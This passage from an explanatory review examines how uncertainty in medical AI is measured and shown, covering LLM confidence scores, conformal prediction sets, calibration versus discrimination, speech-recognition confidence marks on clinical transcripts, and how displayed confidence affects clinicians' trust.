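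*Just how sure are you?* (2026) cites evidence that token probabilities become less reliable after developers train a model on human preferences, a standard step in making a chatbot. Hospitals may also be unable to see these probabilities. Ren and colleagues compared 27 scoring methods but could run only 11 on GPT-4.1, because the other 16 need access to the model's internal workings.

### Asking the model for a number

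The simplest alternative is to ask the LLM how confident it is. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about medical images, lists several ways to do this. The model can be asked for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100%, with or without a warning that it will be punished for a confident wrong answer. It can also be asked for its three best guesses with a probability for each, or for its confidence in words, which the researchers convert to a number.

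A model's stated confidence is generated text, and nothing forces it to match the token probabilities or the model's record on similar cases. It can also change for irrelevant reasons. Ren and colleagues added paraphrases of one or two existing exchanges to consultations, which gave the model no new information. Llama-3.1's stated confidence in individual cases varied about three times as much as a score based on its token probabilities.

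The two methods can be combined. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a score that uses the probabilities of all ten digits the model could write after "0." when it states its confidence. If the model assigns a 60% probability to 8 and 40% to 6, the software treats these digits as 0.85 and 0.65, the midpoints of their ranges, and reports the weighted average, 0.77. This score is more informative than the single digit the model writes, but it still depends on what the model would state about itself.

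### Agreement between answers

Software can also ask an LLM the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks tokens, and count how often the answers agree. If 8 of 10 answers are angina, the score is 80%. Before counting, the software has to recognize answers that mean the same thing in different words, and the extra runs add time and expense.

Agreement measures how likely the model is to repeat an answer, so a model that has learned something false may make the same mistake ten times. Ren and colleagues describe a case where the model has little information about a patient except that he has a fever. He could have flu, a cold or pneumonia, so the answers should vary. But a model biased towards common diseases may answer flu every time, and the perfect agreement then hides how little information it has.

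Asking different models should help, provided they make different mistakes. If two models are each wrong in 10% of cases and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 1%. If they are wrong in the same cases, both will be wrong in 10%, and when they also give the same wrong answer, their agreement is falsely reassuring. Models trained on much the same textbooks and websites probably share many errors.

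Simpler models provide some evidence of this problem. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) tested "deep ensembles", groups of networks trained separately on the same data, on predicting cancer from information such as diet and genetics. Uncertainty should be higher where the prediction is further from the truth, but the correlation between uncertainty and error was only 0.18 for lung cancer and −0.26 for colorectal cancer. Both figures varied a lot, so the negative one may be due to chance. The researchers were also comparing ensembles with their own method, and none of these models was an LLM, so the result is only a hint about how well chatbots from different companies would check one another.

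### Sets of answers instead of a score

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers and states how often such sets will contain the right one. That frequency is the coverage.

Suppose a laboratory has software that sorts images of cells into four categories, and wants 90% coverage. It collects 99 images with known answers that the software was not trained on. For each image, it calculates 1 minus the probability the software gave to the correct category, so a high result means the software did badly. It ranks the 99 results from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. If this is 0.85, the set for a new image will include every category with a probability of at least 15%. An image with probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% gets a set of two categories, while an image with 96% on one category gets only that one.

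The method works because of a simple argument about ranks. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its own result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the correct category is in the set. For *n* images and an accepted error rate *α*, the cut-off is the result at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025), in *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, give the guarantee as:

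1 − *α* ≤ P(the set contains the right answer) ≤ 1 − *α* + 1/(*n* + 1)

With 99 images and an error rate of 10%, coverage should be between 90% and 91%. This holds even if the software's own probabilities are poor, but poor software produces larger sets.

The argument requires new cases to resemble the ones used to set the cut-off, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. In this form, the method also needs a fixed list of possible answers, which suits image categories better than free-text clinical notes.

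### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. If a system gives 80% confidence to many answers, about 80% of them should be right. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps in proportion to group size:

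ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here *n*_b is the number of answers in group *b* and *N* is the total number of answers. Suppose a system gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. In the first group, 75% are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. In the second group, 60% are right, so there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

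Temperature scaling is a common way to reduce this error. A model starts with a raw score *z* for each option and converts these scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number *T* before the conversion:

*p*_i = exp(*z*_i / *T*) / Σ_j exp(*z*_j / *T*)

A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 pushes them apart. Developers choose the *T* that best fits a set of cases with known answers. When there are only two options, a temperature of 2 replaces the odds with their square root. A confidence of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes 3 to 1, which is 75%. A confidence of 60% becomes 55%. If the answers in the example were all choices between two options, the result would be:

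| | Share right | Confidence before | Gap before | Confidence after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 answers | 75% | 90% | 0.15 | 75% | 0 |
| 40 answers | 60% | 60% | 0 | 55% | 0.05 |
| All 100 (ECE) | 69% | | 0.09 | | 0.02 |

The overconfident group is now exactly right and the other group is slightly underconfident, because one temperature has to serve both.

Other corrections can go wrong on small samples. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) tested two of them on models that predict chronic kidney disease, using a test set of 61 patients. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising series of steps, cut one model's ECE from 0.345 to 0.022, but Platt scaling, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve, raised another model's ECE from 0.031 to 0.307.

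Even perfectly calibrated scores may not help a doctor decide which answers to check. A system that gives 70% confidence every time, and is right 70% of the time, has an ECE of zero. But all its answers carry the same score, so a doctor with time to check only 30 of 100 can't use the scores to choose which 30.

The doctor needs a score with good discrimination, meaning that it separates right outputs from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure discrimination with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score that separates them perfectly has an AUROC of 1. The system that always gives 70% has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

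In the example with 100 answers, the AUROC is only 0.58, and temperature scaling does not change it, because the 60 answers still score higher than the 40. A reviewer who checks the 40 lower-confidence answers will find 16 of the 31 errors, compared with about 12 if they checked 40 answers at random. Conversely, a system that gives 95% to all its right answers and 90% to all its wrong ones is badly overconfident about its errors, but a reviewer who knew this could find every error.

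### Do medical LLMs know when they are wrong?

Ren and colleagues tested the 27 methods on 583 cases drawn from synthetic patients, recorded consultations and licensing-exam questions. They revealed each case in six steps, from a single sentence or exchange to the full information. At each step they asked Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1 for a diagnosis, so the errors were ones the models made themselves.

As the models received more information, their accuracy and stated confidence both rose. For GPT-4.1, the correlation between the two was at least 0.98 in all three collections, but each correlation appears to rest on only six points, one for each step, so it describes an average trend. The scores were much worse at separating right diagnoses from wrong ones. The best existing methods of each type had AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.77, and GPT-4.1's stated confidence reached only 0.63 to 0.68.

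No method was consistently reliable. One score based on Llama-3.1's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.77 on exam questions but 0.50 on synthetic patients. Ren and colleagues also built their own method, which looks up the typical features of the suggested diagnosis, notes which ones the patient's account supports, contradicts or leaves out, and asks the LLM for a confidence score based on that comparison. It did better, with AUROCs from 0.67 to 0.80.

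A poor confidence score can do damage when software acts on it. In one test, a chatbot questioned simulated patients until its confidence passed a threshold. When it measured confidence by averaging token probabilities, consultations lasted only about 5 utterances and 24% of diagnoses were right. When it used the confidence it stated, consultations lasted about 25 utterances and 36% were right.

Nazzal (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*. He wrote 45 synthetic vignettes about patients with either probable Alzheimer-type disease or cognitive problems caused by depression, varying how strongly the evidence favoured one diagnosis. Some vignettes were deliberately too balanced to have a right answer. He gave each vignette to gpt-4.1-nano in three formats. In the 108 trials with a right answer, the model was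 correct 93.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 78.4% and an AUROC of 0.88.

The stated confidence did carry information, and it fell by about 5 points when details were missing, but it hardly changed when the evidence conflicted. In moderate Alzheimer-type cases with some signs of depression, the model was right in only 4 of 9 trials, yet its average confidence was 73%. The expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.15 does not show this overconfidence, because grouping answers by score mixed the overconfident errors with many correct answers from easier cases. The ECE equals the gap between overall accuracy and overall confidence, which means the model was underconfident at nearly every level of stated confidence.

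The AUROC is also uncertain because it is based on only seven errors, five of them in that one type of case. It is even harder to measure in better models, which make fewer errors. A newer model, gpt-5.5, got every one of these trials right, so there were no wrong answers from which to calculate an AUROC. Its average confidence was 79%, so its ECE must have been about 0.21, worse than that of the less accurate model.

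The least encouraging result comes from a study of real patients, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026). Google's experimental chatbot AMIE interviewed patients before urgent care visits at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and later on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. During each conversation it kept a list of possible diagnoses with a probability for each, and the researchers logged these lists. Eight weeks after the visit, doctors who had not seen AMIE's list worked out the final diagnosis from the patient's chart. The first diagnosis on AMIE's list matched theirs for 55 of 98 patients.

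The researchers looked at the probability of AMIE's leading diagnosis and at the entropy of the whole list. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread:

*H* = −Σ *p*_i log₂ *p*_i

Entropy is 0 if one diagnosis has all the probability, 1 if two share it equally, and 2 if four do. As the conversations went on, confidence rose and entropy fell, whether or not AMIE ended with the right diagnosis. In the conversations that ended with a wrong first choice, AMIE's accuracy was about the same at the end as at the start. Brodeur and colleagues found no significant difference in uncertainty between these conversations and those that ended with the right first choice.

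This was a demanding test, because in 33 of the 43 unsuccessful conversations AMIE listed the final diagnosis but did not rank it first. No diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, so some of those diagnoses may have been wrong. With so few patients, the study could also have missed a modest difference. Still, a clinician who used these scores to decide which of AMIE's diagnoses to doubt would probably have gained little.

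### How all three results can hold

The three studies' findings are consistent if a model's stated confidence mostly reflects how much evidence it has and how clearly that evidence seems to point to one answer. Suppose a model diagnoses 100 patients after hearing one sentence from each. It gives 40% confidence every time and is right in 40 cases. After hearing the full histories, it gives 80% every time and is right in 80. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated and rises in step with its accuracy. If a researcher pools all 200 diagnoses, the AUROC is a decent 0.71. But a doctor reviewing the 100 diagnoses based on full histories sees 80% on every one and cannot tell from the scores which 20 are wrong.

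The benchmark cases ranged from one sentence to a full account, and Nazzal's vignettes ranged from clear to evenly balanced. A score that only tracked the amount or strength of evidence would have done fairly well on both. In the clinic, every conversation was completed, so AMIE had a reasonably full history for each patient. That probably removed much of the variation that such a score tracks. The remaining errors may have been more like Nazzal's conflicting cases, in which misleading evidence led to a wrong answer without reducing confidence.

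This explanation is plausible but untested. The studies used different models, and AMIE's probabilities came from a running list rather than from asking the model directly for its confidence. A hospital choosing a product can avoid some of the problem by measuring discrimination on its own patients, using as much information as its clinicians will normally have when they see the score. It would need to repeat the test when the vendor changes the model. The test would not show whether clinicians respond sensibly to a good score.

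Scores can also be less reliable on unfamiliar questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports results for a score based on several answers to each question, which averages the confidence stated with the most common answer. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.18 on familiar kinds of questions and 0.31 on unfamiliar ones. Retraining reduced these to 0.10 and 0.18, but the error was still higher on unfamiliar questions.

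### Why a 90% guarantee can fail

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers, with a mathematical guarantee of how often the set will contain the right one. But the guarantee is an average over all patients. Suppose 800 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have common conditions, and the sets contain the right answer for 95% of them. The other 200 have rarer conditions, and the sets contain the right answer for only 70%. Overall coverage is 90%, as promised, but that is not the chance that the set contains the right answer for a particular patient.

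The same sets can miss the target at another hospital even if the software works equally well for each kind of patient. If half of that hospital's patients have the rarer conditions, coverage falls to 82.5%. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which a harder mix of cases gives too little coverage and an easier mix gives too much. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that coverage held on familiar medical images but failed when either the type of image or the mix of diagnoses changed. It recommends collecting new calibration cases whenever this happens.

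The failure can be extreme. Eniolade calibrated kidney-disease models on patients from a hospital in India and applied them to 97 patients in Boston. Prediction sets designed to contain the right answer for 90% of patients did so for only 21% to 25% of the Boston patients. The Boston records lacked seven of the models' 24 inputs, which Eniolade filled in with typical values from the Indian data, and kidney disease was far less common in Boston. No sensible hospital would deploy a model under those conditions, so the result doesn't show how far coverage usually falls.

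In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, You, Ou and colleagues (2026) predicted deaths in intensive care from 106,488 records at 82 US hospitals, with a coverage target of 90%. They compared patients who had a particular measurement on record with those who did not. With one cut-off for everyone, coverage in the worse of the two groups was off target by an average of 2.9 to 4.0 percentage points, depending on the model. The figure was 5.8 to 8.3 points when the researchers moved models between care units of a single hospital, so moving a model to a new ward can evidently be as much of a problem as moving it to a new hospital.

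One remedy, calculating a separate cut-off for each group, reduced these gaps by a median of 1.9 points. But when You and colleagues examined the 82-hospital data one hospital at a time, the improvement shrank for all three models, and the remedy made one of them slightly worse. Pooling the hospitals had let their errors cancel out. For example, if coverage is 84% at one hospital and 96% at another of the same size, the combined figure is the 90% the vendor promised, even though neither hospital has 90% coverage.

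A prediction set can also contain the right answer and still mislead. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (Hagos, Suutala and colleagues, 2026) tested prediction sets on 438 images from cervical smears taken in rural Kenya. Four experts had each labelled every image as normal, low-grade abnormality, high-grade abnormality or artefact. The study combined three image models with three versions of conformal prediction, with a target of 95% coverage. The sets contained the experts' majority label for 89% to 98% of images, so most of the combinations did well by the usual standard.

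However, only about a third of the sets matched the full range of labels that the experts had given. Exact agreement is a strict test because the experts often disagreed, but that doesn't justify including labels that none of the four experts had chosen, which made up between 18% and 37% of a set on average. Sets can include such labels because the guarantee is only about whether the right answer is in the set. Software could achieve 95% coverage by listing all four categories for 95% of images and nothing for the rest. A clinician who reads the set as a list of reasonable diagnoses may therefore order tests for a condition that no expert would have considered.

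An uncertain model should list more possibilities, so a larger set is supposed to warn the user. Hagos and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the images, and separately by giving the models images of bone marrow cells, which were not in their training data. In each test, the sets grew clearly larger for only one of the three models. A small set may therefore mean that the image is easy to classify, or that the model has failed to detect that the image shows something entirely different from its training data.

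## Do confidence marks help people find errors in a transcript?

Confidence marks on transcripts have so far made little difference to how many errors people find. The scores behind the marks miss about half of the wrong words and cannot flag missing words, and readers may check unmarked text less carefully. Comparing the output of several speech recognizers catches far more errors, but only by marking far more words.

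### From a score to a highlighted word

A speech recognizer computes probabilities as it picks words, so it can attach a score between 0 and 1 to each word. Software then highlights the words that score below a threshold. The reader clicks on a highlighted word, replays that part of the recording and corrects the text if necessary. In *Can confidence scores help users post-editing speech recognizer output?*, Endo, Ward and Terada (2002) proposed highlighting suspect words and adding a command to jump to the next one.

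Ha, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Confides*, describe a version built with US intelligence analysts. It underlines each word, varies the line's opacity with the word's confidence score, and shows the score when the user hovers over the word. They demonstrate it on President Nixon's White House tapes. A search for "pandas" finds the word only twice in an hour and a half of audio, once with a score of 52%. The words "pan" and "panther" appear nearby, and replaying the audio confirms that the speakers said "pandas" there too. The scores come from Amazon's transcription service, which does not disclose how it calculates them. Ha and colleagues had not yet tested the tool with users.

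*The Evolution of an Innovative Online Task* (Scott, Gillon and colleagues, 2022) describes a New Zealand tool for assessing five-year-olds' storytelling. The tool shows words with confidence scores below 80% in yellow and those below 60% in red. Research assistants scan the transcript, listen to the child and make corrections. The time needed to transcribe and analyse a story fell from 15–20 minutes to about 7.

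The marks may have contributed nothing to that saving, because the project also trained a recognizer on the children's own stories, which cut its word error rate (WER) from about 50% to about 20%. WER is the number of substituted, inserted and deleted words divided by the number of words spoken.

### Half the errors, and half the marks

Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, measured how well confidence marks would find errors. They ran 90 three-minute English recordings through nine speech recognition systems, including Amazon's, Google's and OpenAI's Whisper. They compared the output with correct transcripts, so the errors were the systems' own.

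Across the nine systems, precision (the share of flagged items that are errors) ranged from 0.41 to 0.55, and recall (the share of errors that are flagged) ranged from 0.36 to 0.64.

Suppose a 1,000-word transcript contains 90 wrong words, and precision and recall are both one half:

| | Wrong words | Right words | All words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Unmarked | 45 | 865 | 910 |

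Of the 90 marked words, 45 are errors and 45 are correct. Another 45 errors are unmarked. The marks are informative, since a marked word has a 50% chance of being wrong, compared with about 5% for an unmarked word. But a reader who checks only the marked words will miss half of the errors.

Precision is low mainly because right words are common. In this transcript they outnumber wrong words ten to one, so wrongly marking just 5% of them produces as many false alarms as correct marks. This is why the nine systems were wrong about half the time when they marked a word, despite fairly good discrimination (AUROCs from 0.68 to 0.87).

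A real product would probably do worse than the systems did in this study. For each transcript, Kuhn and colleagues used the confidence threshold that best balanced precision and recall, and finding that threshold requires already knowing where the errors are. The best threshold averaged 0.55 for AssemblyAI and 0.94 for Google, and for Whisper it varied widely between recordings.

The scores were more useful for finding inaccurate transcripts than for finding individual wrong words. In all nine systems, average confidence tended to be lower for transcripts with higher word error rates, with correlations between −0.42 and −0.88. A hospital could use average confidence to choose which recordings someone should check in full.

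Newer recognizers may have better confidence scores, but Kuhn and colleagues point out that an older generation, which worked quite differently, had much the same problem.

### An experiment without replay

The same team asked 36 students and researchers, all native German speakers, to correct three German Whisper transcripts in which about 6% of the words were wrong. Each participant worked once without marks, once with a balanced threshold that marked about 4% of the words, and once with a high threshold that marked 13% to 21%. A wavy red line, like a spellchecker's, marked the doubtful words.

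Participants' corrections reduced the word error rate by 47% without marks, 48% with the balanced threshold and 45% with the high one. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

With the balanced marks, the odds that a participant would change an error were 2.6 times as high if it was marked. Marks set with the high threshold had no clear effect, and participants rated them as too frequent and mostly wrong. Of the sixteen people who commented on the marks, ten found them irritating and seven said they ignored them after a while.

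However, the main benefit of a mark may be that it shows people which words to replay, and participants in this experiment could not replay anything. They heard the recording once and edited as they listened. Kuhn and colleagues chose this design so that differences in individual effort would not hide the effect of the marks. As a result, a red line could make participants suspect a word that they had no way to check.

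None of the recordings were clinical, and the participants did not take part as clinicians. With only 36 participants, the study could also have missed a gain of a few percentage points. The result is good evidence that marks add little in a single hurried pass, such as correcting live captions, but much weaker evidence about whether they help a doctor who can stop and listen again.

Careful checking can remove more than half of the errors. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* followed 217 dictated notes from two US health care organizations. The error rate was 7.4% in the software's version, 0.4% after a professional transcriptionist edited it and 0.3% after the physician signed it. But transcriptionists do this work full time, and a clinic that uses AI to save time is unlikely to hire one to edit every note.

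### Marked errors gain, unmarked errors lose

In Vertanen and Kristensson's 2008 study, *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition*, 16 volunteers dictated short paragraphs and then tried to click on every error in the transcript. The errors were the recognizer's own, and its word error rate was 8.5%. Participants found 81% of the errors without confidence marks and 84% with red underlining, a difference that could be due to chance.

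The overall figures combine two opposite changes. Participants found 92% of the underlined errors, compared with 81% of similar low-confidence errors without underlining. For errors with high confidence scores, which were not underlined, the share they found fell from 82% to 71%. This fall was not statistically significant, so it may not be real, but it resembles the result for the Australian students, who missed more harmful prescriptions when an alert system was on but raised no alert.

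If both changes are real, marks raise the share of errors that readers find by 11 percentage points among marked errors and lower it by 11 points among unmarked ones. In the transcript with 90 wrong words, a reader would find about five more of the marked errors and five fewer of the unmarked ones, so the total would be 73 with or without marks. Marks would help only if they covered more than half of the errors. Some of the nine systems that Kuhn and colleagues tested did, and others did not.

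Vertanen and Kristensson's speech recognizer is long obsolete, but readers may still shift their attention in much the same way. The study's volunteers had also just spoken the words themselves, which made errors easier to find. Someone reading a transcript of another person's consultation would probably find fewer errors, whether or not it had confidence marks.

A cue for a whole sentence may work slightly better. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, Nowrin and Vertanen (2025) had 48 online workers read sentences aloud to Google's recognizer and listen to a synthetic voice read back the result. Participants correctly judged whether there was an error 85% of the time when the voice slowed down only for low-confidence results, compared with 76% when it was always slow and 80% when it was always at normal speed. The difference from always-slow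 playback was statistically significant, but the difference from normal-speed playback was not, so the study does not show that the cue was better than ordinary playback.

### A missing word has no score

Confidence scores apply only to words in the transcript, so a word the software leaves out has no score and can't be underlined.

*Beyond WER* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated consultation. A patient with a red, tender patch of skin says "I don't see that larger circular rash", but the transcript leaves out "don't", so the patient appears to report the rash. The remaining sentence is grammatical and the patient spoke every word in it, so all of its words could have high confidence scores.

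Kuhn and colleagues had to exclude 7,489 deleted words from their analysis for this reason. Based on the systems' average word error rate, these were probably a little under a fifth of all errors. At that rate, the transcript with 90 wrong words would also have about 20 missing ones, and its marks would cover only 45 of about 110 errors, or 41%.

Missing words are also hard to spot. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, explains that a reviewer has to recognise what is absent as well as correct what is there. Nowrin and Vertanen's participants found 62% of deleted words and 49% of substituted ones, but they had the original sentence on the screen. A doctor can compare a consultation transcript only with memory or with the recording, if the hospital still has it.

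Software can sometimes estimate where a transcript is missing a word. Vertanen and Kristensson's recognizer kept several guesses for each stretch of sound, including that nobody had spoken. When it chose that option with low confidence, the screen showed an underlined gap, which was wider if a missing word was more likely. A gap between "I" and "see" would give a doctor a reason to listen again. None of the nine newer systems provided a score for missing words.

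### Why clinical speech is harder

Word error rate (WER) counts a missing "don't" the same as a missing "um", although only the missing "don't" could change a diagnosis. *WER is Unaware* (2025) proposes grading each error by whether it would change a clinician's understanding of the patient or their decision. Kuhn and colleagues' precision and recall also count all words equally, so they don't measure how many of the dangerous errors would be marked.

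Background noise can make dangerous errors more common while barely changing the word error rate (WER). Jiang and colleagues added noise to 272 recorded interviews of the kind medical schools use in examinations, then transcribed them with Whisper. An LLM turned each transcript into a structured record, and another LLM, GPT-5.2, judged whether the record was unsafe by comparing it with facts that physicians had checked. Steady noise, such as office or cafeteria noise, raised the WER by only 0.71 percentage points but nearly doubled the rate of unsafe records.

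In the noisy versions, a patient who could climb three or four flights of stairs before getting breathless was recorded as managing only three or four steps. Two hours of intense pain became two days. In another case, Whisper added a question about blood in the stool and the words "I take Metformin" to a conversation about an ankle. All of these errors read like normal clinical statements. The study did not look at confidence scores, so it's unclear whether confidence marks would have helped readers find them.

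Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, reviewed 32 studies of speech recognition in healthcare and found several recurring problems:

| Type of speech | Reported errors |
|---|---|
| Drug names | Systems almost never transcribed "metoprolol succinate" correctly |
| Short replies | Google's and Amazon's systems got sounds such as "mm-hm" (yes) and "uh-uh" (no) wrong more than 90% of the time, usually by dropping or distorting them |
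| Numbers, negatives and sides | Radiology reports contained "one" instead of "none", and confused left with right |
| Psychiatric language | A system missed about one in five depression-related terms and did even worse on statements about self-harm |
| Accent and dialect | Error rates were higher for Black speakers than for white speakers, and for radiologists who spoke English as a second language |

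Many of these studies tested older products, so the exact rates may no longer hold, but drug names are still a problem. Meijer and de Jong found that the scribe in their Amsterdam clinic sometimes recorded medication perfectly and sometimes got it plainly wrong. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) adds that transcription is harder when people talk over one another or mix languages, and that doctors in India have many patients and little time to notice mistakes.

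Confidence scores partly reflect this difficulty. *Evaluating Web-Based Automatic Transcription for Alzheimer Speech Data* found that both confidence and accuracy were lower for people with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment than for healthy people, so their transcripts would have more errors and more marks. But Kuhn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the scores become less reliable as recognition gets worse. If so, the marks would be least reliable for the patients whose transcripts most need correcting.

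### Comparing eight recognizers

Another way to find doubtful words is to transcribe the same recording with several systems and mark the places where they differ. Karbalaie, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review*, tried this with eight systems on 50 YouTube clips of medical teaching, just over eight hours in total. Their software lined up the eight transcripts word by word, took the most common version at each position and counted how many systems had produced it.

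One person then listened to the clips and corrected the transcripts. The error rate was 0.6% for words on which seven or eight systems agreed, 17.2% where four to six agreed, and 56.3% where three or fewer did. Marking every word on which six or fewer systems agreed flagged 28.6% of all words and 93.7% of the errors.

That is a much higher recall than the confidence scores achieved, but precision was only about 21%. At the error rate in this study, a transcript with 90 errors would be about 1,400 words long, and the marks would work out like this:

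| Mark a word if | Words marked | Errors marked | False alarms | Errors unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer systems agree | 39 | 22 | 17 | 68 |
| 5 or fewer agree | 254 | 74 | 180 | 16 |
| 6 or fewer agree | 402 | 84 | 318 | 6 |

Disagreement may be a slightly better signal than a single system's confidence. A rough calculation from the published figures gives an AUROC of about 0.9 for disagreement, compared with 0.68 to 0.87 for the nine systems' confidence, although the recordings were different. But most of the improvement in recall comes from marking many more words.

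Checking only the marked words might take longer than listening to the whole recording. Karbalaie and colleagues hope that clinicians could concentrate on these words instead of reading everything, but 28.6% of the words are marked, or about four in an average 15-word sentence. If a reader spent three seconds replaying each of the 402 marked words, the checks would take 20 minutes, while the whole recording would last only about nine. Marks often come in clusters, which would save some time, but perhaps not enough. In the German experiment, participants already found marks on 13% to 21% of the words excessive.

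Some of the false alarms look avoidable. Three of the eight systems matched the consensus of the others only about three-quarters of the time, and if any two of them made an error, the word was marked even when the rest had it right. The software also did not remove punctuation before comparing words, so a comma could apparently count as a disagreement. Better recognizers might find the same errors with far fewer marks, but the study did not test this against the corrected transcripts.

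The 93.7% figure is probably optimistic. Karbalaie and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing the results. The only annotator, a biomedical engineer, sometimes checked for omissions against the consensus transcript and so could have missed errors that most systems shared. The clips were prepared talks by single speakers, without the interruptions and background noise of a clinic.

Of the 4,914 errors, 78 (1.6%) were common to all eight systems. This is reassuringly low, given the concern that models trained on similar material will share errors. But noise in a clinic would affect every system at once, so shared errors may be more common there.

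The method can also catch some missing words. If only one of the eight systems drops "don't", the gap counts as a disagreement, but if most of them drop it, the consensus transcript has no word to mark.

*The California Cognitive Assessment Battery (CCAB)* (Woods, Pebler and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar tool that is already part of a cognitive test for older adults. The tool combines transcripts from seven speech recognizers and can take a reviewer directly to words with low agreement, where the reviewer can see each version and replay the audio. Woods and colleagues say this speeds up review because the reviewer can skip words that are unlikely to be wrong. However, a reviewer who checks only those words with low agreement will miss errors that the recognizers share.

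### No test with clinicians or teachers

No published experiment appears to have compared how clinicians, or teachers who assess students, review transcripts with and without confidence marks. Karbalaie and colleagues say a usability study with clinicians is still needed to measure review time, corrections and workload.

The closest evidence from clinicians concerns a different kind of tool, used at a hospital in Wuhan, China. In *RadCLARE*, Pan, Lou and colleagues (2025) describe software they built to check the text of radiology reports for problems such as misspellings, left-right mix-ups or a body part that does not match the patient's sex. When a radiologist submits a report, a pop-up window shows any suspected errors. In a test on 1,000 reports with naturally occurring errors, precision was 88% and recall was 86%. After the hospital introduced the tool in July 2023, the recorded error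 rate fell from 4.19% to 0.85%.

This fits Vertanen and Kristensson's view that highlighting helps if it is accurate enough. But the study compared two periods, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed. The software itself presumably counted the errors, since there were 1.4 million reports, and if so, neither rate includes errors it cannot detect. The 1,000 test reports contained 506 errors, about 12 times the rate the hospital recorded before it had the tool. When errors are rarer, a larger share of the alerts will be false. Because the software checks only text, it cannot detect when a fluent, plausible sentence differs from what the radiologist said.

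Of the 46 radiologists who used the tool, 44 were satisfied with it, but satisfaction does not measure how many errors they found. Atiku and colleagues found that independent audits often uncovered more errors in speech-recognized notes than users had noticed. They give no single figure for the gap, and their review is not always careful with numbers. For example, it lists 71% among word error rates, when this was the share of emergency department notes with at least one error. Still, clinicians who overlook errors in their notes cannot easily judge whether marks have helped them find more.

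A useful trial would have clinicians correct transcripts of real consultations, with the recordings available to replay. A random half of the transcripts would carry confidence marks. The trial would need to count corrections to marked, unmarked and missing words separately, because a gain on marked errors could hide a loss on the others.

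## What does showing confidence do to users' trust and decisions?

People tend to trust an AI suggestion less when its confidence score is low, and to follow it more often when the score is high. This improves decisions only if the AI's errors tend to get low scores. So far, one display has clearly improved clinicians' answers, in a trial where the researchers planted the errors themselves.

### Clinicians hesitate at low scores

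Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 US clinicians to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. About 60% were radiologists, and the rest were oncologists and other staff involved in breast cancer care. The team had trained the AI, an image classifier, on a public set of 780 images. It was right about 81% of the time, and the researchers did not stage its errors.

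All participants went through the same five stages in the same order, with ten images in each. They worked alone in the first stage and saw the AI's diagnosis in the second. The third stage added a percentage for each possible diagnosis, the fourth highlighted the suspected tumour, and the fifth showed the AI's confidence in different highlighted areas. Participants rated how much they trusted and agreed with each suggestion on a five-point scale. If they disagreed, they gave their own diagnosis.

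A score counted as high if the AI gave its leading diagnosis at least 90% confidence, and as low otherwise. Compared with suggestions that had no score, low scores reduced trust by 0.16 points and agreement by 0.19 points, and clinicians took longer to decide. High scores raised trust by 0.10 points and agreement by 0.11 points, but both increases could easily be due to chance.

The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that high scores "substantially increased trust but also led to overreliance". The results do not support the first half of this claim. The second half depends on two accuracy figures that are hard to reconcile. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the scores had no effect.)

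| | Change in accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Low scores | −8.7 points | 0.675 |
| High scores | −1.5 points | 0.020 |

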